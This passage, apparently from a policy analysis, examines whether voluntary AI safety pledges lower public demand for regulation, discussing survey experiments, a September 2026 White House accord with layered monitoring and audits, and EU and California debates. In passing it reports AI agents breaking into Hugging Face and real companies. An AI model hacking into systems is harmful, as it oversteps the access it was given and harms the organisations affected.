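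A pledge could increase demand for a law by persuading people that the problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it. Some experiments on other corporate practices found this effect, though it varied with people's politics. However, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) studied a Swiss national referendum and reached a conclusion close to Malhotra's. Corporate behaviour abroad resembles AI safety in that most voters cannot see for themselves whether a company has kept its promise.

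Surveys about AI offer only weak support for the mechanism. If pledges work by building trust, people who trust technology companies should want less regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found no significant association between such trust and wanting less regulation. On average, respondents preferred government authority over AI to private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred company self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the effect of trusting the industry depended on whether the statistical model also included perceived risk. Neither study showed people a pledge and measured their reaction, so neither can rule out the effect that Malhotra and colleagues found.

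### How this differs from provoking opponents

Provoked opponents raise money and hire lobbyists, whereas a pledge leads supporters of regulation to stop asking for it. In the earlier model, this lowers *p*, the chance of a strict rule. This can happen without a lawsuit or a super PAC, so a count of counter-mobilization would miss it. It can also look like inoculation, because opponents are quiet in both cases. Telling the two apart requires checking whether advocates are still introducing bills.

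In the invented example for the first-step argument, a 2-percentage-point change in the chance of a strict law was worth $100 million to a company. A pledge that lowered the chance by that much would be worth far more than the cost of publishing a safety plan. But the experiments suggest that a pledge works only if the whole industry joins, so a company that signed alone would gain little. Each company would therefore like its rivals to sign too, and a president can solve that problem by inviting all their chief executives to sign together.

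Companies also have little reason to make such pledges unless they think a law might come. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that faces both an activist group and a government. If the government could regulate, the company regulates itself to prevent that, and activists boycott it to make a law more likely. Without a government, the option to self-regulate harms the company because it gives activists something to gain from a boycott. The timing of the AI pledges fits the idea that companies make them when a law seems possible. The 2023 commitments came a few months after ChatGPT had alarmed legislators, and the next White House agreement came two months after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

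### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

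Wiener gave up outside audits, among other provisions, to pass SB 53, so on paper the accord includes something that California could not get. But the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public sees the results only if the company publishes them. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable.

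Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted companies to police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. But the accord leaves room for a law: its text says that codifying the measures may eventually make sense.

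The administration relied partly on promises, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several leading AI companies, and that a new federal task force was considering how to apply existing liability laws to them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors.

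CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They would also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. It was too early to know whether they would keep these promises, but the deadlines make it possible to check, which was mostly not possible with the 2023 commitments.

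By the end of November, the accord had not visibly reduced demand for legislation, if that was its purpose. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that members of both parties supported compulsory rules for frontier developers, and that proposals ranged from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Lau and colleagues were tracking statements by lawmakers, including incoming committee chairs, who promised to investigate AI companies and other technology firms.

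This is a poor test of the experiments because so much else happened in those two months. The public had just learned that AI agents had broken into real companies, and an election had put a hostile party in charge of Congress. Demand for a law might have been even higher without the accord. The accord also fell short of the industry-wide pledge that worked best in the experiments. Its six signatories included xAI, which had not signed in 2023, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had.

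### One record, two arguments

Supporters and opponents of legislation both cite voluntary compliance. In Europe, opponents cited it first, in the 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. About 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, which had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

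In California, supporters used the same point in favor of legislation, saying that a law copying what companies already did would cost them almost nothing. Such a law imposes costs only on companies whose conduct it changes. Higher compliance with the voluntary commitments therefore strengthens the case that a law would cost little and weakens the case that it is needed. The average compliance of 53 percent that Wang and colleagues found partly supports both arguments.

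Anthropic's dropped pledge is another reason for a law, however well companies comply on average, since a company that complies today may stop when its rivals catch up. But turning promises into law also makes companies more careful about what they promise. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a lawyer would tell the company to commit to less in it.
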